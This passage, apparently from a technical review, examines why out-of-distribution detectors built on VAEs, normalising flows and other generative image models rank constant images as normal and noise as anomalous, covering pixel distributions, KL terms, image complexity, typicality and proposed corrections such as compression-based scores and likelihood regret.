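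Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2021), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, showed the effect on real images. They trained a Bernoulli VAE on Fashion-MNIST and gave it MNIST digits, which it reconstructed as something more like clothes. These reconstructions scored worse than those of real clothes on squared error and two other measures of image similarity, but the two sets' cross-entropy scores overlapped. All four measures compared the same pairs of images, so the choice of measure caused the failure. In a related ensemble of autoencoders, the share of black pixels in an image correlated with its Bernoulli log-likelihood at 0.81. Digits have more black background than clothes, so they can score better even when the model reconstructs them badly.

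### The continuous Bernoulli and its U-shaped curve

Bernoulli probabilities add up to one over black and white alone, so the cross-entropy is not a proper log-likelihood for grey pixels. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019), in *The continuous Bernoulli*, repaired this by adding the missing normalising constant. Their density for a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 is

$$p(x\mid\lambda) = C(\lambda)\,\lambda^x(1-\lambda)^{1-x}, \qquad C(\lambda) = \frac{2\tanh^{-1}(1-2\lambda)}{1-2\lambda},$$

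with $C(0.5) = 2$. The decoder now outputs $\lambda$, and the reconstructed pixel is the mean of the distribution, which differs from $\lambda$ except at 0.5. The constant $C(\lambda)$ is smallest at 0.5 and grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 0 or 1. Adding it makes the model mathematically correct, but it strengthens the preference for black and white pixels.

The table gives the negative log-likelihood per pixel, in nats, when the reconstruction is perfect. Values can be negative because a probability density can exceed one.

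| Grey level | Bernoulli | Continuous Bernoulli | Gaussian with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.919 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.562 | −0.41 | 0.919 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.325 | −1.30 | 0.919 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.056 | −3.61 | 0.919 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | No lower limit | 0.919 |

Under the continuous Bernoulli, a 32×32 colour image (3,072 values) with every value at 0.1 has a log-likelihood about 4,000 nats higher than one with every value at 0.5, even if the model reproduces both perfectly.

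Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, measured this on constant images ranging from black to white. The log-likelihood from a continuous Bernoulli VAE was highest for black and white images and lowest for mid-gray ones. They also calculated the best score each image could get, assuming perfect reconstruction, and it varied with shade in almost the same way. Most of the variation between constant images therefore came from the pixel distribution rather than from how well the model reconstructed them.

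The bias also affects the ranking of normal images. When Chauhan and colleagues sorted Fashion-MNIST images by likelihood, the most likely images had large black areas and the least likely had many intermediate greys.

Because of this bias, a detector can flag constant images without having learned much about the training data. If half the pixels of every normal image are black and the other half are spread evenly over all the greys, a perfectly reconstructed normal image has a loss of 0.25 nats per pixel under the ordinary Bernoulli. A perfectly reconstructed constant image has a higher loss if its grey level is between about 0.07 and 0.93. The AUROC on constant images would then be about 0.86, although the model reconstructs every one of them without error. The detector would be responding to greyness, and would score the darkest and brightest constants as more normal than the training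 images.

### The categorical distribution

In theory, a categorical distribution over the 256 brightness levels, which Xiao and colleagues used, avoids this bias. If the decoder gives the correct level a probability of one, the reconstruction loss is zero, whether that level is black, grey or white.

In practice the decoder is never certain, and Chauhan and colleagues found a U-shaped curve here too. They trained a categorical VAE on CelebA portraits and tested it on constant images at levels from 0 to 255. To find the cause, they averaged the decoder's output over all CelebA test pixels at each of five brightness levels. The decoder concentrated its probability tightly around the correct level for pixels near black or white, but spread it more widely for pixels in the middle of the range, which left less for the correct level.

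They attribute the difference to the ends of the scale. No level lies below 0 or above 255, so probability that would fall outside this range has to go to levels inside it. Suppose the decoder spreads its probability in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five levels. At mid-grey, the correct level gets a probability of about 0.08, a negative log-likelihood of 2.5 nats. At black, half the curve would lie below zero. If the decoder scales up the remaining half to sum to one, the correct level gets about 0.15, or 1.9 nats. The difference of 0.6 nats per pixel value adds up to roughly 1,900 nats over a 32×32 colour image, even though the decoder is equally uncertain in both cases.

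The curve may help explain two of Xiao and colleagues' results. Their Fashion-MNIST VAE scored digits as more normal than clothes, which fits a bias towards black pixels. Their CIFAR-10 VAE gave constant images very widely spread scores, as expected if the likelihood favours flat colours near the ends of the scale over mid-greys. They did not report scores by brightness, so neither explanation has been tested directly.

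### Contrast

Constant images have no contrast, so a bias toward high or low contrast changes how they rank relative to photographs. Chauhan and colleagues made artificial images with contrast ranging from high to low and scored them with a continuous Bernoulli VAE and a categorical VAE. The continuous Bernoulli VAE gave higher likelihoods to high-contrast images, and the categorical VAE gave higher likelihoods to low-contrast ones.

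Both models probably reconstruct high-contrast images less accurately. For the categorical VAE, Chauhan and colleagues found that this decides the ranking, because its formula has no term favouring extreme pixel values that could offset the errors. The continuous Bernoulli has such a term, and it can outweigh large errors. Suppose an image's pixels are all 0.1 or 0.9, and the model reconstructs them as 0.25 and 0.75. The mean squared error is 0.0225, but the negative log-likelihood is −0.95 nats per pixel, lower than the value of 0 for a perfectly reconstructed mid-grey constant image.

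The continuous Bernoulli VAE showed the same preference on photographs. Among CelebA portraits, it gave the highest likelihoods to faces that stood out against dark backgrounds. It also gave high likelihoods to photographs of German traffic signs from GTSRB, which it should have flagged as out-of-distribution.

The two distributions should therefore treat constant images differently. A categorical likelihood favours flat images in general because they are easy to reconstruct, and favours black and white ones most. A continuous Bernoulli likelihood also favours black and white images but penalises mid-grey ones, and this penalty can offset the advantage that mid-grey images get from accurate reconstruction. To remove both biases, Chauhan and colleagues propose correcting the scores for brightness and stretching the contrast of every image.

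### A Gaussian decoder with fixed variance

With a Gaussian of fixed variance $s^2$, the negative log-likelihood of an image given its reconstruction is $D\,e(x)/2s^2$ plus a constant, so every perfect reconstruction gets the same score. Some researchers consider a Gaussian unsuitable for images because it assigns some probability to impossible pixel values below 0 and above 1, but it doesn't bias the score towards any grey level.

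Yong and colleagues compared the three distributions on four pairs of datasets. These are the AUROCs for their plain autoencoder, which has no KL term.

| Trained on | Tested on | Bernoulli | Continuous Bernoulli | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.978 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.442 | 0.436 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.601 | 0.607 | 0.038 |

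Switching from a Bernoulli to a Gaussian likelihood turned an inverted ranking on MNIST digits into a nearly perfect one, but it had the opposite effect on house numbers when the model was trained on CIFAR-10. A VAE gave similar results. With the switch, its score rose from 0.393 to 0.987 on digits and fell from 0.604 to 0.045 on house numbers.

Contrast is a likely reason for the opposite results. House numbers generally have less contrast than CIFAR-10 photographs, and both Bernoulli distributions penalise low contrast. That penalty makes house numbers look more suspicious and partly hides how well the model reconstructs them. The Gaussian has no such penalty, so the good reconstruction determines the ranking. Yong and colleagues inspected the images and found that the reconstructed house numbers closely resembled the originals. They suspect that the CIFAR-10 models had merely learned to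 copy their inputs.

Each distribution also changes the training loss, so the table's results reflect both training and scoring. Yong and colleagues did not test constant images. For those, a Gaussian decoder removes the U-shaped curve but shares squared error's problem that a model trained on photographs reconstructs flat images too well.

### What the KL term could add

The VAE's likelihood also depends on the code. If a constant image has an unusual code, the KL term could raise its loss even if the reconstruction is perfect. Each dimension of the code whose mean is $\mu_j$ from the centre of the prior adds $\mu_j^2/2$ to the KL term, which also grows when the encoder's distribution is narrow. *Multi-Mode Quantum Annealing for Generative Representation Learning with Boltzmann Priors* (2026) separates these two effects in a VAE that learns its prior, and predicts that anomalies will have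 both improbable codes and narrow encoder distributions. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) relies on a similar expectation. Training keeps the KL term small for normal images, so it should be large for unfamiliar ones.

In the full likelihood, however, the reconstruction term is summed over thousands of pixels and can be much larger than the KL term. With a Gaussian decoder with $s = 0.1$, a 32×32 colour photograph with a mean squared error of 0.01 has a reconstruction term $3{,}072 \times 0.01/0.02 = 1{,}536$ nats larger than that of a perfectly reproduced constant image. If one number in the constant image's code lay ten standard deviations from the centre of the prior, it would add only about 50 nats to the KL term. That number would have to lie about 55 standard deviations away to add 1,536 nats. Photographs also have a KL term, so the constant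 image's KL term would have to exceed the photograph's by 1,536 nats to close the gap.

The code of an unfamiliar image may also be ordinary under the prior. *Resultant* shows a two-dimensional plot of codes from a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. The codes of MNIST digits lie apart from those of clothes but are much harder to tell apart from random codes drawn from the prior. The KL term compares a code with the prior, not with the codes of the training images, so it can stay small for digits. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) notes that its theoretical guarantee of a large divergence does not extend to VAEs, because the guarantee requires a smooth, invertible mapping.

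Combining the two terms can make detection worse than using either alone. In *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood*, Huang, He and Lui (2024) trained a VAE of the same design as Xiao and colleagues' on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN. The length of the code vector and the squared error each separated the two datasets more clearly than the ELBO did. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the two terms can cancel out. An image with an improbable code can still get a high likelihood if it is reconstructed well, and a badly reconstructed image can look less suspicious if its code is unusually probable. The first case would include a well-reconstructed constant image with an unusual code.

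VAEs with several layers of codes have a related problem. According to *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021), the lowest layer can hold enough fine detail to reconstruct familiar and unfamiliar images equally well. Detection then depends on the KL term, but the layers with the most dimensions dominate that term. Those layers mainly describe low-level features, while information about what an image depicts tends to be in the smaller top layers.

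Yoon and colleagues scored a VAE with both reconstruction error and likelihood, and including the KL term made almost no difference on constant images. When they held out one MNIST digit at a time, the average over the ten digits was 0.839 with reconstruction error and 0.813 with likelihood. Likelihood did slightly better on some digits, such as 0 (0.967 against 0.954), but clearly worse on 9 (0.614 against 0.721).

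### Changing the weight of the KL term

A β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a factor $\beta$ during training. A small $\beta$ allows more detailed codes, while a large one pulls the codes towards the prior. With a Gaussian decoder, training minimises

$$\frac{D\,e(x)}{2s^2} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

which leads to the same solution as an ordinary VAE whose decoder variance is $\beta s^2$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10 is therefore equivalent to making the decoder's standard deviation ten times as large.

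Xiao and colleagues tried this range with their categorical decoder, to which the exact equivalence does not apply. The table gives the AUROCs for likelihood, including those of the ordinary VAE at $\beta = 1$.

| $\beta$ | Constant, trained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN, trained on CIFAR-10 | Constant, trained on Fashion-MNIST | Noise, either training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.319 | 0.189 | 0.982 | 1 |
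| 0.5 | 0.279 | 0.171 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.258 | 0.193 | 0.928 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.268 | 0.194 | 0.928 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.968 | 1 |

For the CIFAR-10 model, no value of $\beta$ comes close to correcting the inverted ranking on constant images, and the AUROC shows no steady trend as $\beta$ changes.

A larger $\beta$ pulls the codes of photographs towards the prior, but it may do the same to the codes of flat images, so it need not widen the gap between the two. Xiao and colleagues changed $\beta$ only during training and scored every model by its ordinary likelihood, so their results do not cover a detector that gives the KL term more weight in the score.

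## How image complexity links the two results

Models without a bottleneck or a KL term can also rank noise as suspicious and constant images as normal. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained two such models on CIFAR-10 and scored images from twelve datasets. The models were Glow, an invertible network, and PixelCNN++, which predicts one pixel at a time. Both gave constant images the highest average likelihood and noise the lowest. Under PixelCNN++, constant images averaged 0.25 bits per dimension, CIFAR-10 test images 2.21 and noise 8.22, just above the 8 bits per value that uniform noise carries. Serrà and colleagues propose that constant images and noise are at opposite ends of a scale of image complexity, which likelihood mostly follows.

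### From noise to a constant image

To test this, they made a series of images ranging from noise to a constant image. They divided uniform noise into square blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide and replaced every pixel in a block with the block's average. A width of 1 leaves the noise unchanged, and a width of 32 covers the whole image, which becomes constant. The likelihood under Glow rose as the blocks grew, and PixelCNN++ gave similar results.

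Serrà and colleagues conclude that complexity plays a major role, because the images differ only in block width. But averaging also lowers the contrast, since the average of $k \times k$ independent pixels has $1/k$ the standard deviation of a single pixel. The table gives the expected properties of these images, assuming the averages are rounded to whole brightness levels.

| Block width | Separate values per image | Standard deviation, in brightness levels | Information, in bits per pixel value | Mean squared distance from mid-grey |
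|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 74 | 8 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 768 | 37 | 1.8 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 192 | 18 | 0.39 | 0.0052 |
| 8 | 48 | 9 | 0.08 | 0.0013 |
| 16 | 12 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 32 | 3 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

The constant images at the end of the sequence are therefore almost all close to mid-grey. Contrast and complexity fall together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes. Stretching every pooled image back to full contrast would separate their effects. Closeness to mid-grey doesn't fully explain the high likelihood, though, because the ordinary constant test set contains random colours and still had the highest likelihood of the twelve.

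### Compressed size as a stand-in for the model

The theoretical measure of an image's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute this length, but any lossless compressor gives an upper limit. Serrà and colleagues therefore compressed each image using PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, and divided each compressed size in bits, without the file header, by the number of pixel values.

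The correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was between −0.90 and −0.96 for the models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on model and format, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for those trained on Fashion-MNIST. The next table compares AUROCs for the CIFAR-10 models with those of a score that uses only PNG size and treats larger files as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

| Test images | PNG size | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
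|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| MNIST | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| SVHN | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Traffic signs | 0.356 | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| CelebA | 0.414 | 0.621 | 0.624 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.548 | 0.663 | 0.642 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A PNG encoder has never been fitted to CIFAR-10, yet it produces the same perfect score on noise and the same inverted rankings on simple images as the trained models. Training does help on traffic signs and portraits, where the models' AUROCs are more than 0.2 higher than the encoder's. Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size from the score because the models' results overlap with the encoder's.

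The correlations cover all the datasets at once, so a few extreme groups such as noise and constants can make them strong even if the images in between follow no pattern. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by ranking only CIFAR-10 test images, from most to least likely under each model and from smallest to largest JPEG file. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90 between the two rankings for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image pixel by pixel.

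Lu and colleagues also derived density estimates from two networks that learn image features rather than likelihoods. The estimates from one of them, I-JEPA, had a correlation of 0.58 with JPEG size. The other, DINOv2, ranked CIFAR-10 images almost independently of the rankings from PixelCNN++, iGPT and the diffusion model. DINOv2 did follow the general pattern on larger ImageNet photographs, so they suspect that enlarging the small CIFAR-10 images caused the exception.

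Damaged photographs show the effect too. *The Signal in the Noise* scores altered copies of CIFAR-10 images by the likelihood of a continuous normalising flow. Its AUROC was 1.00 on copies with added Gaussian noise, 0.20 on blurred copies and 0.19 on copies with altered contrast. The pattern also appears in brain recordings. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), resampled recordings got higher likelihoods than normal ones, and the most heavily resampled got the highest.

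### Likely images and typical images

A high likelihood for a constant image need not mean that the model is wrong. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian distribution centred on a flat grey image. The grey image is the most likely one, but samples almost never look like it. With $D$ pixel values and standard deviation $\sigma$, nearly every sample lies about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ from the grey image, because vastly more images lie at that distance than close to it. For a 32×32 colour image, $D$ is 3,072, so the distance is about $55\sigma$, and the grey image has a log-likelihood $D/2$, or 1,536 nats, above that of an average sample.

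The same reasoning extends to smooth images. Suppose a model treats each pixel as its neighbour plus a Gaussian deviation, whose typical size matches the training photographs. Every deviation in a constant image is zero, so apart from the starting pixel it gets the highest possible likelihood, again about 1,536 nats above an average image from the model. The model would still practically never generate a constant image. Complexity and typicality are compatible explanations in this example, because perfect smoothness makes a constant image both likely under the model and atypical of real photographs.

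Nalisnick and colleagues point to a real case. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, although nobody had seen the model generate one. They therefore propose checking whether an image belongs to the *typical set*, the images whose negative log-likelihood is close to the average $H$ for the model. For a single image the score is

$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right|,$$

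with $H$ estimated from the training images. It flags an image for being too likely as well as for being too unlikely.

Typicality does not seem to be the whole explanation, because this test works at both ends of the complexity scale but can fail in between. With a two-sided score of this kind on Glow, Serrà and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.963 on constant images and 1.000 on noise. On CelebA portraits, the same score got only 0.458, compared with 0.621 for plain likelihood.

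A second version applies to normalising flows, invertible networks such as Glow that turn each image into a code of the same size. If the codes of training images follow a standard Gaussian, their length should be close to $\sqrt{D}$, so the score is the difference between an image's code length and $\sqrt{D}$. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) includes both versions among its baselines. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, tested the code-length version on pooled noise and got these AUROCs:

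| Block width | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.573 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.369 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| 16 | 0.964 | 0.817 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Noise in blocks of four looks like a coarse mosaic, but the CIFAR-10 flow rates it as more typical than real CIFAR-10 images. Osada and colleagues explain that codes get shorter as images get simpler. Codes are too long for full noise and too short for constant images, so they reach the typical length at some level of complexity in between. For the flow trained on SVHN, whose images are simpler, detection is weakest at wider blocks. The codes of SVHN's house-number images have the typical length for the CIFAR-10 flow, which gives an AUROC of 0.479.

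*The Signal in the Noise*, from May 2026, measured how several scores depend on the PNG size of CIFAR-10 test images. PNG size strongly affected likelihood, typicality and DoSE, which checks whether the likelihood and two related quantities have unusual values. The typicality test flagged some genuine CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the most suspicious images. Only the paper's own score, SITN, showed no dependence on PNG size. SITN does not use the likelihood. It tests whether the numbers in an image's code look like independent Gaussian draws.

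### Inside a normalising flow

Osada and colleagues also ask why simple images get high likelihoods in flows. A flow $f$ turns an image $x$ into a code $z = f(x)$, and

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det J_f(x)\right|.$$

The first term is higher when the code lies in a dense part of the code distribution. The second, the volume term, measures how much the flow stretches space around the image. Osada and colleagues link both to compressed size $C(x)$ through the inequality

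$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{L^2}\,(1-P) \leq c\,e^{C(x)},$$

where $P$ is the probability of a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the code, $L$ limits how far the flow can stretch distances there, and $c$ is a constant. For a simple image the right side is small, so $P$ or $L$ has to be large. A large $P$ would put the code in a dense region, and a large $L$ leaves room for a large volume term.

The inequality is weaker than it looks. Osada and colleagues derive it partly from their own measurements, and their analytical derivation covers only images that follow a simple Gaussian. In 3,072 dimensions, a small ball also contains almost no probability wherever it is placed, so $P$ stays close to zero. The inequality therefore mainly constrains $L$ and doesn't force the codes of simple images towards the centre.

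The experiments are more convincing. Osada and colleagues found that $\log p(z)$ rose as images became simpler in all five flow architectures they tested, and the volume term also rose in the three flows where it can vary between images. Lu and colleagues found that the volume term almost completely determines how Glow ranks CIFAR-10 images, with a correlation of 0.998, compared with 0.588 for $\log p(z)$. But the two flows with a fixed volume term show the same bias toward simpler images, so that term cannot be the general cause.

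### Does the bias come from the training images?

Yoon and colleagues attribute the failure to a model's inductive bias, meaning the tendencies that come from its architecture and training method rather than from the data. Removing simple images from the training set is one way to test this. Lu and colleagues used trained models to find the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest likelihood, which are the most complex, and trained new models on those alone. They also trained models on only the single least likely image, which was the same photograph for iGPT, PixelCNN++ and Glow. The table gives the correlation between each new model's ranking of the test images and the ranking from the same architecture trained on all of CIFAR-10. Ranges cover two points in training.

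| Training images | iGPT | PixelCNN++ | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most complex 10% | 0.80–0.94 | 0.91–0.98 | 1.00 |
| One complex image | 0.94–0.96 | 0.13 | 0.84–0.89 |
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The models still ranked simple images as most likely after training on complex ones, so a surplus of simple training images cannot explain the bias. Architecture alone doesn't explain it either, because iGPT and PixelCNN++ have practically none of the bias before training, although Glow has some. After training on one image, PixelCNN++ ranked test images more by how closely their colours and textures resembled that image.

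This supports Yoon and colleagues, but the data may still matter. Even in a cluttered photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A model that learns only this regularity will give its highest likelihood to constant images, as in the neighbour example. Training on uniform noise would be a clearer test, because noise has no such regularity and a model that fitted it perfectly would give every image the same likelihood.

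The results count more clearly against an older explanation. According to Lu and colleagues, earlier work by Nalisnick's group approximated the log-likelihood near the average image and predicted that datasets with less pixel variance would score higher. This fits SVHN scoring higher than CIFAR-10, since their variances are 0.0502 and 0.0626. Lu and colleagues then added weak Gaussian noise to SVHN. They give the noise variance as 0.0064, but SVHN's variance rose by only 0.00004, so 0.0064 must be the standard deviation, or about 1.6 brightness levels. With the noise added, SVHN's variance was still only 0.0503, but every pixel was harder to predict, and Glow gave SVHN a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10.

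*The Signal in the Noise* mentions another explanation, that the model estimates the probabilities wrongly. The ranking of constant images can't be used to choose between this explanation and typicality, since even a correct model could rank them first. Generated images are more useful evidence. If SVHN images were typical of what a CIFAR-10 model had learned, the model should sometimes generate them, but Nalisnick and colleagues note that it never does.

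### What carries over to reconstruction error

Glow can recover any image exactly from its code, so its reconstruction error is zero for noise, photographs and constant images. Its bias therefore cannot come from poor reconstruction. An autoencoder's error depends on what its code leaves out, which depends only partly on image complexity.

The pooled noise's lower contrast is enough to reduce an autoencoder's error. If a linear model can reproduce flat mid-grey, its expected error cannot exceed the mean squared distance from mid-grey. At a block width of 8, that distance is 0.0013, so the expected error is well below the illustrative threshold of 0.005 even if the model reproduces none of the blocks.

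Likelihood and reconstruction scores give different results on near-constant images. For example, if a grey image has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels, the noise carries about 4.4 bits per pixel value. That is twice the average for CIFAR-10 images under Serrà and colleagues' PixelCNN++, so a likelihood score should flag the image as out-of-distribution, but an autoencoder's reconstruction error would be too low to flag it. Likewise, the faint noise that reversed Glow's ranking of SVHN would add only about 0.00004 to the squared error.

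A checkerboard of single black and white pixels should have the opposite effect. It compresses almost as well as a constant image, but it consists entirely of the fine detail that a short code learned from photographs discards. If a linear autoencoder reconstructed it as mid-grey, the error would be 0.25, three times the error on noise.

Complexity also cannot explain why the training set matters so much. A constant image is simpler than any picture of clothes, and its compressed size does not depend on the detector's training set. Xiao and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST VAE and Yoon and colleagues' MNIST autoencoder detected most constant images, but every detector would score these images as normal if complexity decided the ranking.

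Diffusion models are a closer comparison because they learn to restore images from noisy versions. Their likelihood bound is a sum of contributions from many noise levels. Goodier and Campbell (2022) found that image complexity strongly affects the contributions from low noise levels, where the model mostly has fine detail left to restore.

Rao and Moyer (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*. A rectified flow learns to turn noise into images along straight paths. Rao and Moyer mixed each image with several random noise samples, averaged the network's predictions to estimate the original image, and measured the squared error. They used this error to find out which images the network had memorised, but it is also a reconstruction error without a bottleneck.

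On images held out from training, this error correlated with compressed size at 0.83 for CIFAR-10, 0.88 for SVHN and 0.78 for TinyImageNet. The correlations were lower on the training images (0.60, 0.85 and 0.53), perhaps because the network had memorised some complex images and could restore them unusually well. The flow's likelihoods were also highest for visually simple photographs. Rao and Moyer compared images only within each dataset and did not test noise or constants, so these correlations show a complexity bias among ordinary images but not how far it extends towards very simple or very complex ones.

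## What the proposed corrections do to each kind of image

Detectors trained on photographs already catch noise, so a correction has to raise the outlier scores of constant images without lowering those of noise. These aims conflict if the correction compensates for simplicity, because this lowers the scores of complex images, such as noise, relative to simple ones. Whether noise is still detected depends on how far its score exceeded those of photographs before the correction, which varies between models.

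### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues subtract an image's compressed size $L(x)$ from its negative log-likelihood $-\ell(x)$, both in bits per pixel value:

$$S(x) = -\ell(x) - L(x)$$

A higher score marks an image as more likely to be out-of-distribution. The score can be interpreted as a comparison of two models, the trained model and a lossless compressor. The compressor serves as a general model of all images, in which an image with a file of $B$ bits has probability $2^{-B}$. The score is positive if this general model describes the image in fewer bits than the trained model. For images like those in the training set, the trained model should use fewer bits, which gives a low score.

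A constant image compresses to almost nothing, so its score is close to its negative log-likelihood, which averages 0.25 under the paper's PixelCNN++. Noise averages 8.22 under the same model, and no compressor can average less than 8 bits on it, so its score is at most about 0.2. Constant images and noise therefore get similar scores, although constant images are the least complex and noise is the most complex. Photographs score lower than both because the trained model encodes them in far fewer bits than a general-purpose compressor does.

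The correction gives an AUROC of 1.000 on both constant and noise images with Glow and PixelCNN++, whether the training set is CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST and whether the compressor is PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF. The choice of compressor matters more for some real images. For Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC is 0.841 with PNG, 0.493 with JPEG2000 and 0.997 with FLIF.

With a VAE, the same correction fixes the detection of constant images but ruins the detection of noise. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to their CIFAR-10 VAE, it scored 1 on constant images with both PNG and JPEG2000, but only 0.032 on noise with PNG and 0.054 with JPEG2000. They attribute this to the narrow range of the VAE's likelihoods. The average negative log-likelihood is higher for noise than for CIFAR-10 photographs by 5.33 with Glow and 6.6 with PixelCNN, but by only 1.86 with the VAE. Glow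 and PixelCNN model every pixel, while the VAE's bottleneck discards some of the information in an image.

For example, suppose a photograph compresses to 5 bits per pixel value and noise to 8. Under Glow, the photograph scores $4.05 - 5 = -0.95$ and the noise $9.38 - 8 = 1.38$, so the noise is more suspicious. Under the VAE, the photograph scores $4.12 - 5 = -0.88$ and the noise $5.98 - 8 = -2.02$, so the photograph is more suspicious. This is because the compressed size is 3 bits larger for the noise than for the photograph, while the VAE's likelihood term is only 1.86 bits larger.

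Xiao and colleagues may have subtracted file sizes in bits from likelihoods in nats, which would explain some of the failure. The VAE's figures for CIFAR-10 are probably in nats, and converting them to bits widens the gap from 1.86 to 2.68. In the example, the photograph would then score 0.94 and the noise 0.63, which is still the wrong order, but a photograph that compressed to more than about 5.3 bits would rank correctly. Chauhan and colleagues also found that the correction did much worse on noise with several of their own VAEs, including those trained on SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-10.

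The correction can also make real images harder to detect when they are more complex than the training images. When Xiao and colleagues trained a VAE on SVHN, the correction with PNG lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.982 to 0.524. The corrected score also did poorly for the Glow model they trained on SVHN, separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of only 0.518.

### Comparing with a background model

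Jie Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019 to replace the compressor with a second model. It has the same design as the main model but is trained on copies of the training images in which random values replace a share of the pixels. This should destroy the objects but preserve the general statistics of the background. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the main model's should then cancel the background's contribution, and a low result suggests that the image is out-of-distribution.

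Xiao and colleagues tested the background-model correction with VAEs, replacing 20% of the pixels in the background model's training images with random values for CIFAR-10 and 30% for Fashion-MNIST. The correction scored 1 on noise for every training set. Because the background model has seen random pixels during training, it probably gives noise a higher likelihood than the main model does, which makes the difference strongly negative.

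On constant images, the likelihood-ratio method scored 0.470 after training on CIFAR-10, 0.136 after training on SVHN, and 0.775 after training on Fashion-MNIST, where plain likelihood scored 0.928. A constant image contains no object, so both models may describe it about equally well, and the difference between their likelihoods then carries little information. Xiao and colleagues point out that the method needs the two models to differ clearly in how well they predict individual pixels, and that a VAE's bottleneck smooths out the background in both. On SVHN images, their CIFAR-10 VAEs scored only 0.265, compared with the 0.912 that Ren and colleagues reported with a different type of model.

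### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues designed their own score, *likelihood regret*, for VAEs. It measures how much an image's likelihood improves when the encoder adapts to that one image:

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the image with the trained VAE.
2. Starting from the trained encoder, take 100 gradient steps that raise the ELBO for this image alone, keeping the decoder fixed.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adapted encoder, and subtract the first estimate.

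If $\phi^*$ and $\theta^*$ are the trained weights of the encoder and decoder, and $\hat\phi_x$ are the encoder weights after adapting to image $x$, the score is

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\hat\phi_x) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi^*).$$

The trained encoder should already give nearly the best code for a familiar image, so searching for a better one gains little. For an unfamiliar image, the encoder may miss a better code. Likelihood regret scored 0.974 on constant images and 0.994 on noise with the CIFAR-10 VAE, and 1 on both with the Fashion-MNIST and SVHN VAEs.

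A constant image can have a large regret even if its reconstruction looks right. Suppose the decoder gives each pixel value a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five brightness levels, and the encoder's code makes a uniform grey image three levels too bright. This error lowers the log-likelihood by $3^2/(2\times 5^2) = 0.18$ nats per pixel value, or about 550 nats over a 32×32 colour image. A small change to the code that darkens the whole image would recover nearly all of that loss. A photograph's errors are mostly in fine detail, which no code can restore, so its likelihood has less room to improve.

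The bottleneck cannot store noise, so even a better code will not reproduce it. The gain may instead come from avoiding bad guesses. If the encoder encodes noise as some texture, the decoder gives high probability to the wrong pixel levels, and a code for a vaguer image would give the correct levels more probability.

Likelihood regret depends on the encoder generalising badly. In a linear VAE with a Gaussian decoder, the best encoder is also linear. If the training images vary in every direction, the encoder that is best for them is also best for every other image, so the regret would be zero for photographs, constant images and noise. The score therefore works only because real encoders are non-linear, and training does not guarantee that they handle unfamiliar images badly.

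Across the KL weights and network widths that Xiao and colleagues tried with CIFAR-10, the detection score for regret stayed above 0.94 on constant images and above 0.97 on noise. On SVHN images, the widest network scored 0.79, compared with 0.875 for the standard one. The widest network had overfitted its training images, which also increases the regret of ordinary test photographs.

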